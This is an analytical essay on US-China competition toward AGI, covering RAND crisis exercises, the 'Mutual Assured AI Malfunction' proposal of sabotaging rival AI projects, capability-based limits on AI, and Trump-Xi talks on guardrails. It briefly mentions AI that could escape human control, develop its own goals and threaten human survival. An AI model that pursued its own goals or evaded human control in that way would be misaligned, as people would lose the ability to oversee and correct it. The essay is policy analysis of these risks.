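RAND has run exercises to see how people reason when an AI crisis arrives before the government is ready. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs of one scenario, Two Moonshots. Someone playing the National Security Advisor led the participants through the crisis, and the participants had to recommend a course of action to the president.

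In the first turn, participants received a fictional intelligence report that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a program to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company had passed a performance threshold that it claimed represented AGI, and it asked for direct government support.

Participants had to judge technical claims they had no good way to check. The Chinese schedule made sense only if money could buy AGI in a year, and the American company that claimed to have AGI already stood to gain if the government believed it. Participants also wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether the first country to reach AGI would keep its advantage, but the government lacked that ability.

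Participants' advice depended on their assumptions and priorities. Those who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever got it first wanted an aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing. Participants also disagreed about how much time they had, largely because they defined AGI differently.

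The scenario was too easy in one respect, because the intelligence report told participants what China's leaders had decided, which is the question American estimators have most often got wrong. Real agencies would probably have had a disputed source and evidence of a few ambiguous purchases. Participants also had reason to doubt the schedule, since the fictional Chinese budget was less than a third of what four American companies planned to spend in 2026.

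Girven, writing in the newsletter of RAND's AGI project, says the exercises are meant to improve preparedness, not to predict anything. RAND could also use them to test how much an estimate matters, by giving half the groups a report with a 12-month schedule and the other half one with a five-year schedule, then comparing their advice.

### Can fear of a race start one?

If American officials rush to build AGI because they wrongly believe China is doing so, Beijing may respond, and its response will look like proof that the officials were right. Participants at the Capitol meeting warned against describing the competition as a symmetrical race, given Beijing's emphasis on adoption.

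The warning against calling this a race is more convincing for governments than for companies. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist also talks openly about AI that improves itself. American and Chinese laboratories are already competing, and they probably won't stop because Washington avoids the word "race". But neither government has announced a crash program, and each would find it much harder to hold back once the other had.

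*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes opposing views on whether a fast race is the main danger. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI, when neither side knows what the other can do and both may miscalculate. A faster and more open race would shorten that period. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the problem, because companies and countries that fear losing cut corners on safety and security.

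Kreps's argument depends on the race being open as well as fast. Competitors usually hide more when they fear losing, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report suggest. A fast, secret race would have the dangers that both authors describe. But slowing down would prolong the uncertainty that worries Kreps, unless the two sides used the time to learn more about each other.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

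*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the two countries can avoid a race because each can sabotage the other's project. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. It argues that no government could let a rival monopolize AI far better than humans, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it controlled the AI and would endanger everyone if it lost control. A government that tried for such a monopoly should therefore expect others to disable its project first.

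Hendrycks and colleagues describe escalating attacks a state could make on a rival's AI project. The state would begin by spying on the rival's developers. It could then secretly degrade their training runs, openly launch cyberattacks on their data centers' cooling or power, and as a last resort bomb the buildings. Defenders would struggle to prevent this, because data centers above ground can't withstand hypersonic missiles and building one underground could take three to five times as long. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a US Manhattan Project for AI to provoke this kind of attack.

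The plan relies on good intelligence. In the nuclear case, each side threatened to retaliate after an attack, which would be hard to miss. Here, a state would have to act before any attack, based on its judgment of a rival's progress and intentions. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a project can expect sabotage if "*any* rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". On the estimates of the time, the United States would have had reason in 2002 to sabotage an Iraqi nuclear program that didn't exist, and no reason before 1949 to sabotage the Soviet one.

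AI progress may be hard to judge. Even METR's staff, working inside Anthropic with the company's help, found much of the evidence ambiguous. A foreign intelligence service would see less of it and might also have less time to judge it. Hendrycks and colleagues think automated research could compress ten years of progress into one.

Secret sabotage also weakens the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often fail on their own, which would help an attacker avoid blame. But they say each side's readiness to attack must be common knowledge, and a developer who blames a failed run on a software fault hasn't been deterred. A developer whose run fails by accident might also blame China and retaliate.

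Hendrycks and colleagues answer some of this. They don't want states to rely on espionage alone, and they think the threat of sabotage would give each side the leverage to demand inspections. They suggest that AI systems could do the inspecting and report only whether a facility was breaking the rules, which would protect its secrets. Their best argument is probably that governments will behave this way whether or not anyone recommends it, so it is better to agree on the rules. But this makes the plan depend on inspection, and the AI inspectors they describe don't exist yet.

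The plan also conflicts with protecting laboratories. Security that prevents theft also stops a rival that is deciding whether to attack from seeing what a laboratory is doing. A government that takes the threat of sabotage seriously would have to let the rival see enough to be reassured, without letting it steal the models.

Two other contributors to Kreps and colleagues' collection question how much danger sabotage would remove. James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let a country destroy all of an opponent's nuclear weapons in one strike, because nobody could test such an attack beforehand and the defender could use decoys. If so, a country that came second would still be safe from conquest and have less reason to attack. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders act on what they believe. They might attack out of fear of a weapon that can't be built, so an estimate that corrected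 such a fear could be as useful as one that gave the right date.

### Limits tied to what AI can do

Governments and companies could agree in advance on what to do when AI reaches certain abilities, and the plan would be the same whether that happened in 2028 or 2045. The Federation of American Scientists suggests thresholds such as automating research and development or working for long periods without supervision.

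Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, made a prominent proposal of this kind on November 30, 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want the laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They suggest using perplexity as the measure, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one in ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower perplexity.

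Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Developers also improve models by rewarding them for completing tasks, which can make them far more useful without making them better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity would push laboratories toward that kind of training. A limit based on unpublished tests of dangerous abilities would avoid part of Kaplan's objection to perplexity.

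Hendrycks and colleagues reject voluntary limits for another reason. Armed forces want the very abilities that would trigger a halt, such as hacking, and nobody could verify that the other side had stopped. Chinese laboratories would also have to join eventually, because they trail American companies by three to seven months and could, within a year, pass a limit those companies were observing. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety measures affect the race so little that "even the sign is uncertain". That may be true of testing and reporting rules, but a long halt would give up much more of the American lead.

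Using these limits still requires some forecasting, because safeguards take time to build and a laboratory that starts only when it reaches a limit will be too late. But the laboratory would need to forecast only a year or so ahead, and forecasters have a much better record over that period than anyone has for an AGI date.

### What Trump and Xi said

American policy on AI limits has been hard to follow. After meeting Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, President Trump said they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails" (The Star, *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi*, 2026). On September 24, before their next summit, Trump said both countries wanted to leave AI as it was and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026). The summit still produced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for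 communicating about AI incidents. Days later, Trump did not want to govern the technology jointly with Xi, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC that they favored "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also promised that day to block strong regulation of AI. The next day he spoke of "joint guardrails", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the only concrete example, saying the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision that uses AI and that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent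 says* (2026)).

China's record of the meeting is short and adds little, jacquesthibs notes. But on November 16 an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, had warned that AI could develop its own goals and threaten human survival. One China specialist called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative publication. The article did not call for slowing down, and it may express only the journal's view. It is still useful evidence about Chinese intentions, because a party that feared losing control of AI would have its own reason to want limits.

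Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the military pledge would work. It would be very hard to verify, because an inspector can count missiles but can't tell from outside whether a person or a program approved a launch. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in Kreps and colleagues' collection, describe this as a general problem, because military and civilian AI are often identical. They propose that leading states and companies agree on standards, such as distinct hardware, that would make military systems recognizable.

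McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, doubts that Beijing will negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and recommends a narrow dialogue backed by pressure through chip controls. Washington's recent policy looks similar, since the government tightened those controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Chinese analysts could read the same events as proof that the United States wants to win and is using talks as cover. Like American analysts, they have to judge the other side's intentions, and Trump's changing statements give them poor evidence.

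The incident channel requires less trust than a treaty and makes sense on any timeline. If a training run failed in Shanghai, a message from Washington might persuade Beijing that it was an accident. But Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Officials could settle both questions without agreeing on when AGI will arrive.
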